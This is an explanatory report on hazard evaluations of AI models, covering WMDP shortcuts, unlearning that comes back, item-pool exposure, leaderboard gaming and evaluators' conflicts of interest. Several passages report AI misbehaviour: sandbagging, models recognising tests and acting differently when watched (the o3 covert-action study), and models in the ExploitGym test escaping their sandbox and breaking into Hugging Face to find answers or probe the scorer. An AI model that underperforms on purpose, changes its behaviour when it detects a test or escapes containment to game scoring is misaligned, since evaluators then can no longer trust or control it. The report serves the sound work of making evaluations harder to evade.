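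*SHRED* (2026) questions whether the removal texts, which researchers are supposed to make the model forget, contain the tested knowledge. It reports a search of those texts for long words from each correct answer. At least one word turned up for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. If a method still lowers the cybersecurity score to 25%, it has probably suppressed much more than what the removal texts contain, or damaged the model's ability to answer that kind of question.

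A score well below the 25% expected from guessing would be suspicious. On 1,273 questions, guessing has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so a model that scored 15% would almost certainly be using some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. A developer could evade this check by making the model guess.

### Shortcuts in the questions

Models can answer many WMDP questions without the relevant knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part, and that three models given the four options without the question scored between 50% and 55%. Contamination is unlikely to explain the score of the best of the three, Llama 3.3, because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out.

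All three models got 405 of the 1,273 biology questions right in this way. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and kept the other 868 as a harder version. A model they had trained on ordinary data scored 73.3% on the easily guessed questions and 43.2% on the rest.

These shortcuts can make scores too high or too low. A model that knows little biology can score well above 25% and set off a false alarm. A developer could also lower the score by making the model worse at multiple-choice questions without reducing its knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their own experiment by giving their models extra practice on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Scores on the harder WMDP questions rose by only about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain why some of the models did badly.

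### Knowledge that comes back

O'Brien and colleagues' main experiment compared two ways of getting a low score. The first was to train models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch without the hazardous knowledge, using software to discard documents that contained several terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary. The stricter version of this filter discarded about 8% of the documents. The second was "circuit breaking", which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text.

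The two approaches performed similarly in ordinary testing, with circuit breaking doing slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers trained the models further, circuit breaking soon stopped working, even when the extra training had nothing to do with biology. The filtered models kept their low scores after the same training, and they also resisted training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text.

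Secret questions help little here, because a model with scrambled activations can do badly on both published and secret questions while the knowledge remains easy to recover. To detect this, an evaluator has to try to restore the knowledge and then retest the model, which requires either the weights or permission to train the model through the developer's servers. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledged that their own method did not stop people from teaching the knowledge back to an open model.

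Shallow removal may protect against many users if they can reach the model only through an API and cannot retrain it. It offers much less protection once the developer publishes the weights, because users can then retrain the model.

The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A low score on a test without search tools is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could do when given documents.

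### Models that recognise a test

A model can also get a misleading score without its developer removing anything. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines "sandbagging" as intentional underperformance by a model during evaluation, often to avoid extra oversight. On a safeguard test, the equivalent would be refusing more requests because the model has detected the test. In both cases, the model has to distinguish a test from ordinary use, which is easier if it has seen the test in its training data.

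*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from ordinary use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. This figure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older models from the same company.

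These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The experiment also did not distinguish remembering a particular published question from noticing that something looks like a test, or measure whether the models changed their behaviour.

Better evidence on behaviour comes from a joint Apollo Research and OpenAI project on covert actions by models, described in Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between what a model writes and how it behaves.

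Reading a model's reasoning may miss much of its awareness of being tested. Apollo Research reports that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic analyzed the model's activations and found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research evaluates models for AI companies and uses these results to argue that outside evaluators need deeper access, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

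Other studies have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which remarks about being tested had little effect on behaviour. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, which makes test recognition a more immediate worry for safeguard tests than for a quiz like WMDP.

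In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, and with 13.2% when the researchers added that a grader would assess the response. A safeguard test that included such a notice would make these models look safer than they are.

But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the researchers described the situation as real. So the models may have been reacting to any wording that made the request sound serious, rather than only to signs that they were being tested. The experiment also did not test for memorised refusals, since the researchers changed the framing of the requests and not the models' exposure to them.

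### When the format gives the test away

Keeping the questions secret does not help if a model reacts to the test's format, much as Volkswagen's software reacted to laboratory conditions.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six open models, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined what such a classifier detects by training one on a small Llama model's activations for standard test questions and ordinary chat. She then had another AI model rewrite ordinary user requests in test formats such as multiple choice. The classifier labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. It missed every test question written as conversation, and making ordinary requests more formal had almost no effect.

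A classifier that Devbunova trained on examples that mixed format and purpose mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. So the model's activations contained information beyond format that could separate the two groups. But she studied one model and did not look at its behaviour, so her results don't show that the model used either kind of information.

Nayan and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models directly to identify tests. One version of Gemma 2 had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508, close to chance, on prompts that mixed format and purpose. It had apparently been identifying tests by their format.

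A developer could deliberately train its model to do badly on any four-option question about pathogens. The model would then fail secret questions as well as published ones, so an agency may gain little by replacing 200 published four-option questions with 200 secret ones in the same layout.

Changing the test format would make it harder to hide what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues also used 1,076 WMDP questions without showing the options, and measured which answer the model gave the highest probability. An agency could also test the same knowledge in an ordinary-looking conversation or a longer task. If a model scored 30% on multiple-choice questions but answered 65% of the same questions correctly in conversation, ignorance would be a poor explanation for the first score, because answering without options is normally harder.

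The agency could also measure how easily models recognise its test and publish the result while keeping the questions secret. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting such measurements alongside test results. A high figure would be a reason to try another format before relying on a low capability score, though it would not prove that a model had changed its behaviour.

### What would show that a developer had done it

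The WMDP experiments show that a developer could lower a model's hazard score while keeping most of its general ability. The researchers lowered the scores openly, in an effort to make models safer, so the experiments are not evidence that any company has done this to escape restrictions. The o3 experiment is not evidence that OpenAI cheated either. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite work suggesting that o3's tendency to reason about tests emerged from training meant to improve its abilities.

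Honest safety work can look much like gaming to outsiders. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had said they filter harmful material from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A low score after such filtering might mean that the model lacks hazardous knowledge, or that the developer removed only a narrow set of facts that the published test happens to cover.

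A much lower score on public items than on equivalent held-out ones would suggest narrow removal, and a score that jumped after a little retraining would suggest shallow removal. Neither would establish intent, because a developer that used WMDP's own removal texts in good faith could produce the same pattern. To show that the developer meant to deceive the evaluator, an investigator would need evidence such as internal messages about getting under the limit or training records showing that it targeted the test questions.

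## How held-out and rotating item pools work and wear out

A held-out test item is reliable only until the developer has seen it, so a custodian needs a pool of more items than it uses in any one test, and adds new items as it retires old ones. A writer drafts each item, a reviewer checks it, and often the item gets a trial run. The custodian then uses the item in tests, which exposes it to developers, and eventually retires it and perhaps publishes it.

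### Writing and trying out items

AILuminate, a safeguard test from MLCommons, measures how often chatbots give unacceptable answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, from weapons to privacy. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how MLCommons bought the prompts. It considered more than 25 organisations, invited six to make full proposals and hired three. The suppliers wrote prompts in which users ask for harmful help directly or try simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Their contracts barred them from selling the same prompts to anyone else.

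Fifteen volunteers then read 30 to 50 prompts each, across four languages, to check whether they were realistic. They covered at most 750 prompts, while the English version alone has 24,000. Safeguard prompts have no answer key to get wrong, so a light check is less risky here than for a capability test. Ghosh and colleagues think the software that marks the answers is the largest source of error.

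The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions based on the ARC-AGI puzzles, does much more testing on people. It recruited more than 400 untrained participants for the second version of the puzzles (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Between two and ten people attempted each task (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and the foundation kept a task in its evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). This catches impossible tasks like the ones OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified.

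The third version consists of small video games without instructions. A developer writes a concept for the team to review, builds a prototype, and tests it on colleagues and then on outsiders. Software plays each game at random for up to a million steps to check that nobody could win the later levels by luck. The foundation also checks whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

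Hazard questions are harder to test on people than puzzles, which anyone can attempt. Only a virologist can say whether a question about a failed virology experiment has one right answer, and each expert who tries the question could also leak it.

### Who sees which items

AILuminate has 24,000 English prompts, which MLCommons drew at random from one pool to form a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. Developers can get the full practice set on request, and anyone can download a tenth of it. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for grading. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set, and it watches for signs that models have been fitted to the older prompts.

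MLCommons forbids developers from studying the hazard categories and then training their models to selectively refuse questions on those topics. Developers must also label results from a retired version of the test as obsolete. A violation, even an accidental one, can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons relies partly on periodic declarations from developers to enforce these rules.

ARC Prize divides its hidden items by how evaluators access the model. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the first version had 800 public tasks, 100 private ones and 100 "semi-private" ones for models behind commercial APIs. The second version has 120 tasks in each hidden set. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a program competing on the private set runs on isolated machines without internet access and has 12 hours to solve all 120 tasks.

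China's rules require a large question bank but do not hide it from the developer. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national standards committee TC260, calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk. Most of these risks concern political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content rather than hacking or weapons. The developer tests the model on at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and tests the model on at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

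The company builds these question banks itself and may carry out its own assessment. It should update the 2,000 questions at least once a month, but TC260 does not say how many the company has to replace, so it could change very few.

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025 with the same minimum sizes and monthly updates. These are in an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% pass mark is in the main text. The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of safety questions to improve the model and then test it again. Its instructions for building the assessment bank do not require companies to keep that bank's questions out of training. A high score may therefore mean only that the model has learned acceptable answers to the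 company's own questions. Monthly updates would make the score more informative if the company tested the model on each new batch of questions before training on it.

### How quickly a pool is used up

Suppose a custodian has 2,000 items and draws 300 at random each time it tests one of a developer's models. The items pass through the developer's API, so the custodian counts every drawn item as seen. Each item has an 85% chance of being left out of any one test. After *t* tests, the share of the pool the developer has seen is therefore

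1 − (1 − 300/2,000)^t = 1 − 0.85^t

which is 56% after five tests and 80% after ten. The table compares this with draws of the size used in the Chinese rules, supposing that an outside custodian kept the questions and never replaced any.

| Tests taken | 300 of 2,000 items | 1,000 of 2,000 items | 300 of 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 28% | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 56% | 97% | 99% |
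| 10 | 80% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

By the sixth test in the first column, the developer has already seen about 167 of the 300 items it receives. If its model has memorised those 167 and can answer 40% of the rest, it will score about 73%.

The custodian could avoid this by never using an item twice with the same developer, but the pool would run out after six tests. Alternatively, it could replace some of the used items each time. Let N be the size of the pool, m the number of items drawn for each test, and r the number of seen items the custodian replaces afterwards. If E items have been seen, the next test exposes about m(1 − E/N) more. The number of seen items stops growing when this equals r, which gives

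E/N = 1 − r/m

If each test uses 300 items and the custodian replaces 150 per test, the developer will eventually have seen half the pool. Keeping that share down to 10% takes 270 new items per test. These numbers don't depend on the size of the pool, so a larger pool takes longer to wear out, but the custodian eventually has to write just as many new items per test.

The cost of replacing items depends heavily on their type. WMDP's 4,157 multiple-choice questions cost more than $200,000, or about $50 each, so 270 new ones would cost around $13,000. A long task that takes experts ten hours to write and check, at $150 an hour, would cost $1,500, and 270 of those would cost $405,000 for every test. A custodian with a modest budget could afford to replace multiple-choice questions but might have to reuse the realistic tasks, which are the most informative about a hazard.

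These figures are for exposure to one developer. A company that tests many versions of its models wears out the pool faster than a newcomer does, unless developers share what they see. An agency could also get more use from new items by testing several companies on them in the same week, before any company had time to train on them. This would be hard to schedule because companies finish their models at different times. Evaluators could reuse items for much longer if they ran the test in a secure enclave that hid the items from the developer.

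### What scores give away

Developers can learn about a hidden test set from their scores, even if nobody outside the custodian reads the items. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on ARC's hidden tasks over four years, and that ARC's makers took this as a sign that solvers had become fitted to the tasks. With so many attempts, some changes raise the score by luck, and competitors keep those changes.

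*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone who knows nothing about the subject can use repeated scores to do better than chance on a hidden test. In its example, competitors submit lists of yes-or-no answers to a fixed set of questions and receive a score for each list. A cheat can submit many random lists, discard those that score below 50%, and take the majority answer to each question from the rest. Each remaining list is slightly better than chance on the hidden answers, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

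With 4,000 hidden answers, 500 random answer lists would be enough to produce a combined list that scored about 58%, though it would still score 50% on new questions.

In general, if a custodian simply reports the score of every submission, the error in the best reported score can grow in proportion to

√(k/n)

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden items. If developers submitted all their entries before seeing any scores, the error would grow far more slowly, with the square root of log(k)/n.

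Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 3 points and a developer's best score on a safeguard test is 81%. If the next version scores 82%, the custodian reports 81% again. If it scores 85%, the custodian rounds to the nearest multiple of 3 and reports 84%. The developer therefore can't use tiny changes in the score to work out which answers were right. Since scores run from 0 to 100, the custodian can announce at most about 34 improvements, however many versions the developer submits.

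With a well-chosen margin, the error is very likely to be no larger than a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

Increasing the number of submissions from 10 to 1,000 on a 4,000-item test multiplies the first bound by ten but raises the Ladder's by only about 13%. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log(k)/n), so the Ladder is close to the best possible.

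The guarantee is much less useful for small hazard tests. With 300 items and 30 submissions, the expression above comes to 0.31, or 31 points, before multiplying by the constant. The Ladder would probably do much better in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The developer could also enter through several subsidiaries, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

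Real competitors may do much less damage than a deliberate attacker. Blum and Hardt re-ran 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a contest to predict photo quality, and found little sign that the teams had fit their models to the hidden answers. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary scores. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a hidden set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already doing what the Ladder does.

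A custodian can also limit submissions, as NIST does for face recognition, or report only whether a model passed. Publishing a grid of which questions each model got right would help outsiders find faulty items, but a developer that had logged the questions could use it to learn which of its model's answers were correct. The custodian could delay publishing the grid until it retires the items.

### Choosing among private versions

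A developer can gain from repeated testing without learning anything about individual items by testing many versions and publishing one. Meta reportedly did this with 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the site did not require developers to publish every result, and that only some developers knew they could test this way. The paper recommends a publicly stated limit on private versions, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing less often than proprietary ones.

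On a hazard capability test, the developer would choose to report the lowest score. Suppose 27 equally capable versions each have a 62% chance of answering any question correctly, and a model needs stronger safeguards if it scores 60% or more. On a 300-question test, each score would have a standard error of 2.8 points. If the results varied independently, the lowest of the 27 would be about two standard errors below the average, at roughly 56%. Similar versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real drop would probably be smaller. Still, an agency should see every result, and it could base its decision on the highest score unless the developer can explain why one version is really less capable.

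### Training on close copies

A secret set can also wear out because the public items resemble it too closely. ARC Prize explains that a developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solve them, then check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of what the private set might contain. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation believes this has happened to the first two versions of its test, intentionally or not.

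The ARC Prize Foundation's evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. ARC puzzles are grids of numbers, and researchers usually display each number as a particular colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt did not mention ARC or the colours, yet the model matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning. The model had almost certainly learned about ARC in training. But it could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages, and the foundation did not measure how much this knowledge raised the score.

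Similar scores on public and secret items can't rule out training on close copies. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that Land's system solved 76.1% of the public evaluation tasks and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. With 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of that difference is about 5.6 points. The test conditions also differed. For the semi-private tasks, Land had to use services that promised not to retain data. This rule was meant to protect the items, but it lowered the system's accuracy and so changed what the test measured.

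Chatbot Arena has a similar problem even though its users write new prompts every day. In an experiment for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training may have taught the model what Arena users ask for and like, and new prompts from the same users would not correct for that.

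ARC Prize now wants test makers to make private items substantially different from anything they publish. This makes it harder to train on close copies of the private items, but also harder to compare public and private scores. AILuminate instead draws its practice and official prompts from the same pool, so a large gap between the two scores would be good evidence of fitting to the practice prompts. A custodian could get both benefits by keeping one private set that matches the public items and another that is deliberately different.

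### Keeping scores comparable

When a custodian replaces items, the new test may be easier or harder than the old one. ARC Prize accepted that scores on its first two versions would not be comparable. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second. A research competition can work this way, but an agency with a fixed limit of 60% needs to know that 60% means the same thing each year.

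Exam boards face the same problem. Truong and colleagues note that psychometricians, who specialise in the statistics of testing, check how SAT questions perform and whether scores are consistent from one sitting to the next. Equating means adjusting scores so that results from different versions of a test are comparable. One common method is to include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in each version.

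Item response theory, the branch of educational testing behind the formula used to find faulty questions in HELM, explains what the anchors do. In that formula, the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves that chance unchanged, so two tests with no questions or models in common have no shared zero point. Suppose 20 anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.5 on last year's scale, but 0.2 when the custodian analyses this year's results separately. The custodian then adds 0.3 to all of this year's abilities and difficulties to make the two scales match.

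Anchors wear out first because the custodian uses them in every test. A developer sees all of them in its first test and again in every later one, while an ordinary item in the earlier example has a 15% chance of appearing in any given test.

Leaked anchors also do more damage than other leaked items, because they shift the scores of every model on this year's scale, including models that never saw them. If some of this year's models have memorised some of the anchors, those items will look easier than they are. The anchors' average difficulty might come out at −0.1 instead of 0.2, and the custodian would then add 0.6 to the scale instead of 0.3. A model that should have an even chance of answering a typical question correctly would appear to have a 57% chance.

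The custodian can find and drop anchors that have become easier than the rest, but this does not work if most anchors have leaked. It can also change anchors every time, linking each year's test to the one before, although small errors build up along the chain.

AI testers have another way to compare the difficulty of old and new items, which exam boards don't have. A model with published weights does not change between tests or retain anything from them, so a custodian can keep a few such models on its own machines and run them on both sets of items without exposing either to a developer. If they all score 5 points lower on the new items, the new test is probably harder. The custodian has to add stronger models over time, because results from a model that fails almost every item are of little use in judging which items are difficult for a leading model.

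AILuminate does something similar by comparing each model with a reference built from the two best-scoring small models with fairly open weights. If a model gives unacceptable answers 2% of the time and the reference does so 1% of the time, the ratio is 2 and the grade is "Fair". Harder prompts might raise the figures to 3% and 1.5%, but the grade would stay the same. But if a better small model lowered the reference to 0.5%, the first model's ratio would be 4 and its grade would fall to "Poor", even though neither the model nor the prompts had changed. Ghosh and colleagues intend the standard to rise in this way. An agency that wanted a fixed limit would need to keep the same reference models.

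### Retiring and releasing items

Publishing retired items lets outsiders find faults that the custodian missed. In 1979, New York passed a law requiring the makers of admission tests such as the SAT to disclose used questions and their answers. Disclosed questions were no longer secure enough to reuse, so the makers had to write more.

The law applied only to questions that counted towards the score, so a test maker could keep anchor questions secret by putting them in an unscored section. The same exemption would help an AI custodian less, because it would keep the anchors from the public but not from a developer that had received them through its API.

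MLCommons owns all its AILuminate prompts and has reserved the right to publish them, so it can release them after retirement but is not required to. Some hazard items will never be safe to publish. For those, a custodian could still publish how many it retired, why, and how scores on them changed over time.

### Protecting the pool from the model

Custodians also have to protect their items from the models they are testing. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models together on ExploitGym, a hacking test made by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards against cyberattack. The models escaped from the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

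Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that the models were looking for the test answers. METR, which published an independent investigation in August, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answer key would not have removed the reason for the attack, and custodians need to protect the scoring software as well. MLCommons already keeps the details of AILuminate's scoring software secret, but for a different reason. A developer who knew them could build the same software into its product, block every answer the software would mark down, and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe model.

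Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's creators, told Bloomberg that models had cheated on the test before, but only within the test environment and its supplied files. His team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them. Doan and Anderson describe a second break-in, at the cloud company Modal, where the affected customer account reportedly contained material from CyberGym, an older test by the same researchers. Anyone on the internet could reach that copy, and Jingxuan He did not know who had set it up.

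The exposure figures for a rotating pool assume that a developer sees only the items drawn for its tests. A model that broke into the custodian's main storage could expose all 2,000 items and their answers at once. Custodians can reduce this risk by putting only the drawn items on the test machine and marking the results afterwards on a separate one. They can't remove every answer from a hacking test, because the flag has to be inside the target system for the model to find. But they can generate a new flag for each run, so that a flag stolen from another copy of the test is useless.

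## Who keeps private test sets, and their conflicts of interest

A custodian chooses which items go into a private test, who sees them and which results to publish. Outsiders can check few of these choices, so they have to rely on the custodian's independence. But every custodian depends on someone for money or for access to models, often a company whose models it tests.

### What custodians depend on

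Taxpayers fund government institutes, but the institutes depend on developers for models to test. Where testing is voluntary, an institute that publishes an embarrassing result risks losing early access to the next model. A government may also want its own country's companies to do well. State control doesn't guarantee honesty, as the corrupt Moscow anti-doping laboratory showed.

Non-profits such as METR and Epoch AI rely on grants and commissions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors have paid for much AI safety research. If those ties biased an evaluator, they would probably make it too ready to find danger, whereas a developer's money would more likely have the opposite effect.

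Non-profits need access as well as money. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet those conditions and still need the company's goodwill, because the company decides who gets access and how much they see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive.

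Developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says this gives developers substantial influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules to correct it.

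Industry consortia such as MLCommons charge membership fees to companies whose models they grade, such as Google. Rival companies have good reason to stop one another from skewing a test in their own favor, but much less reason to object to a test that is too easy for all of them.

Other custodians are companies that also sell to developers. Scale AI sells them training data, and Gray Swan, a security company, sells them testing and safeguards. Truong and colleagues warn that such a company may subtly shape a test to favour paying clients. They rate trust in NIST and Stanford's HELM as high, and trust in Scale's private leaderboards as only moderate. These ratings are their own judgements, and six of the seven researchers work at Stanford.

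### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath tests mathematics, not hazards, but it is the best-known case of a developer paying for a private test set and seeing what was in it. Epoch AI recruited mathematicians to write hundreds of new problems and released the test in November 2024, keeping nearly all of the problems unpublished. The leading models then solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

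Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper only around the time of o3's launch. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. In January 2025, after complaints online, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

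Epoch then published a fuller account, in which it admitted that it should have been more open with contributors. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 and would give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a developer can benefit from early access without breaking a promise not to train on them. It can run several versions of a model on the problems and announce the one that does best, or adjust the prompts and computing time until the score improves. It can also see which branches of mathematics the test covers and train on similar material. With the same access to a hazard test, a developer would learn which knowledge to remove.

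In April 2025, Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't show that the earlier figure was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version in December with more computing time, and the two runs may have used different selections of problems. But for four months, the only published o3 score on the test came from OpenAI, which made the model and owned the test.

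### Scale AI's two businesses

Scale AI launched its private leaderboards, called SEAL, in 2024. It kept the questions secret and used its own experts to write and mark them. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. (Maini also works for DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so he has a commercial interest of his own.)

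The overlap could distort a ranking in two ways, even if nobody at Scale intended it. The training data Scale sells a client might contain tasks much like the ones in the test, which would give the client's model relevant training that its rivals lacked. Or the same experts might write a client's training examples and later mark the test. They would tend to prefer answers written the way they write, and the client's model would have been trained to write that way.

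In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, a company that ranked Meta's models against those of its competitors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work at Meta. Google and OpenAI, whose orders for training data could show Meta what they were working on, reportedly cut back their business with Scale afterwards. Scale has also developed a hazard test, DualChem, with the US government's CAISSI, so its ownership now matters for hazard assessment as well as for commercial leaderboards.

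None of this shows that Scale has favoured anyone. Bansal and Maini, who describe the effect, say they did not see it in the SEAL rankings of the time.

### An experiment with two graders

Bansal and Maini tested the second kind of overlap, between the people who write training data and the people who mark the test. They invented two companies, Alpha and Beta, and used GPT-4o in place of Alpha's human experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Beta's. The two chatbots had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, so neither company had noticeably better experts.

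Each chatbot answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on Alpha's answers (Model A) and another on Beta's (Model B). Both models then responded to 805 separate queries, and each chatbot judged which response was better. Neither company gave its model any information about the test.

| Grader | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
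| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Model A scored 11.6 points higher when its own company marked the test. If the judgements are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" for each grader, dividing the extra choices it gave its own model by the total number of times both graders chose that model:

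- Alpha: (407 − 314)/(407 + 314) = 12.9%
- Beta: (489 − 396)/(489 + 396) = 10.5%

These two findings are the same result with different denominators. Both graders judged the same number of pairs, so if Beta chose Model A 93 fewer times than Alpha did, it had to choose Model B 93 more times. The experiment shows that the graders disagreed in the direction you would expect from their business interests, but it can't show which of them was biased. If the two models were equally good, Alpha was fair and Beta favoured its own, but if Model B was better, Alpha may have been the biased one.

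The disagreement was large enough to matter on a leaderboard. Bansal and Maini converted the results into Chatbot Arena-style ratings. Model A was rated 1003 with Alpha marking and 959 with Beta marking, a difference of 44 points. They note that people publicly discuss leads of only 5 to 20 points.

Human experts might favour a familiar style less strongly than language models, which earlier research found recognise and favour their own writing. The effect would also be smaller on a capability test with a fixed answer key, because markers have little discretion. It could easily matter on a safeguard test, where someone who has spent months writing careful partial refusals for a client may consider such an answer safe, while another marker thinks it reveals too much.

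### Gray Swan and Nvidia

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 tests and reports on 78 models. Two of the tests measure how well 54 models' safeguards resist attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The company writes the tests, keeps the items private and says it publishes every result.

Gray Swan also does business with the companies it rates. When it raised $40 million, it said the money would deepen its partnerships with leading AI developers, and that 11 recent developer reports on new models had cited its work. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings rigorous enough to cite in such reports. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, says the company is releasing 12 new safety tests it developed with Nvidia, one of the developers on the tracker.

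The first results don't suggest that Nvidia got favourable treatment. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Nvidia's models were also among the worst for "reward hacking", or cheating to score well without doing the task.

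Gray Swan may have something to gain from a bad result. It sells training that makes safeguards harder to remove from models with published weights, and the tracker found that such models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. That finding may well be correct, but it also promotes the company's training. On 2 December, Gray Swan added a prompt-injection result for the same Nemotron model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet". It has used the name Cygnet for models trained with its own safety methods, so it appears to be grading its own product on its own test.

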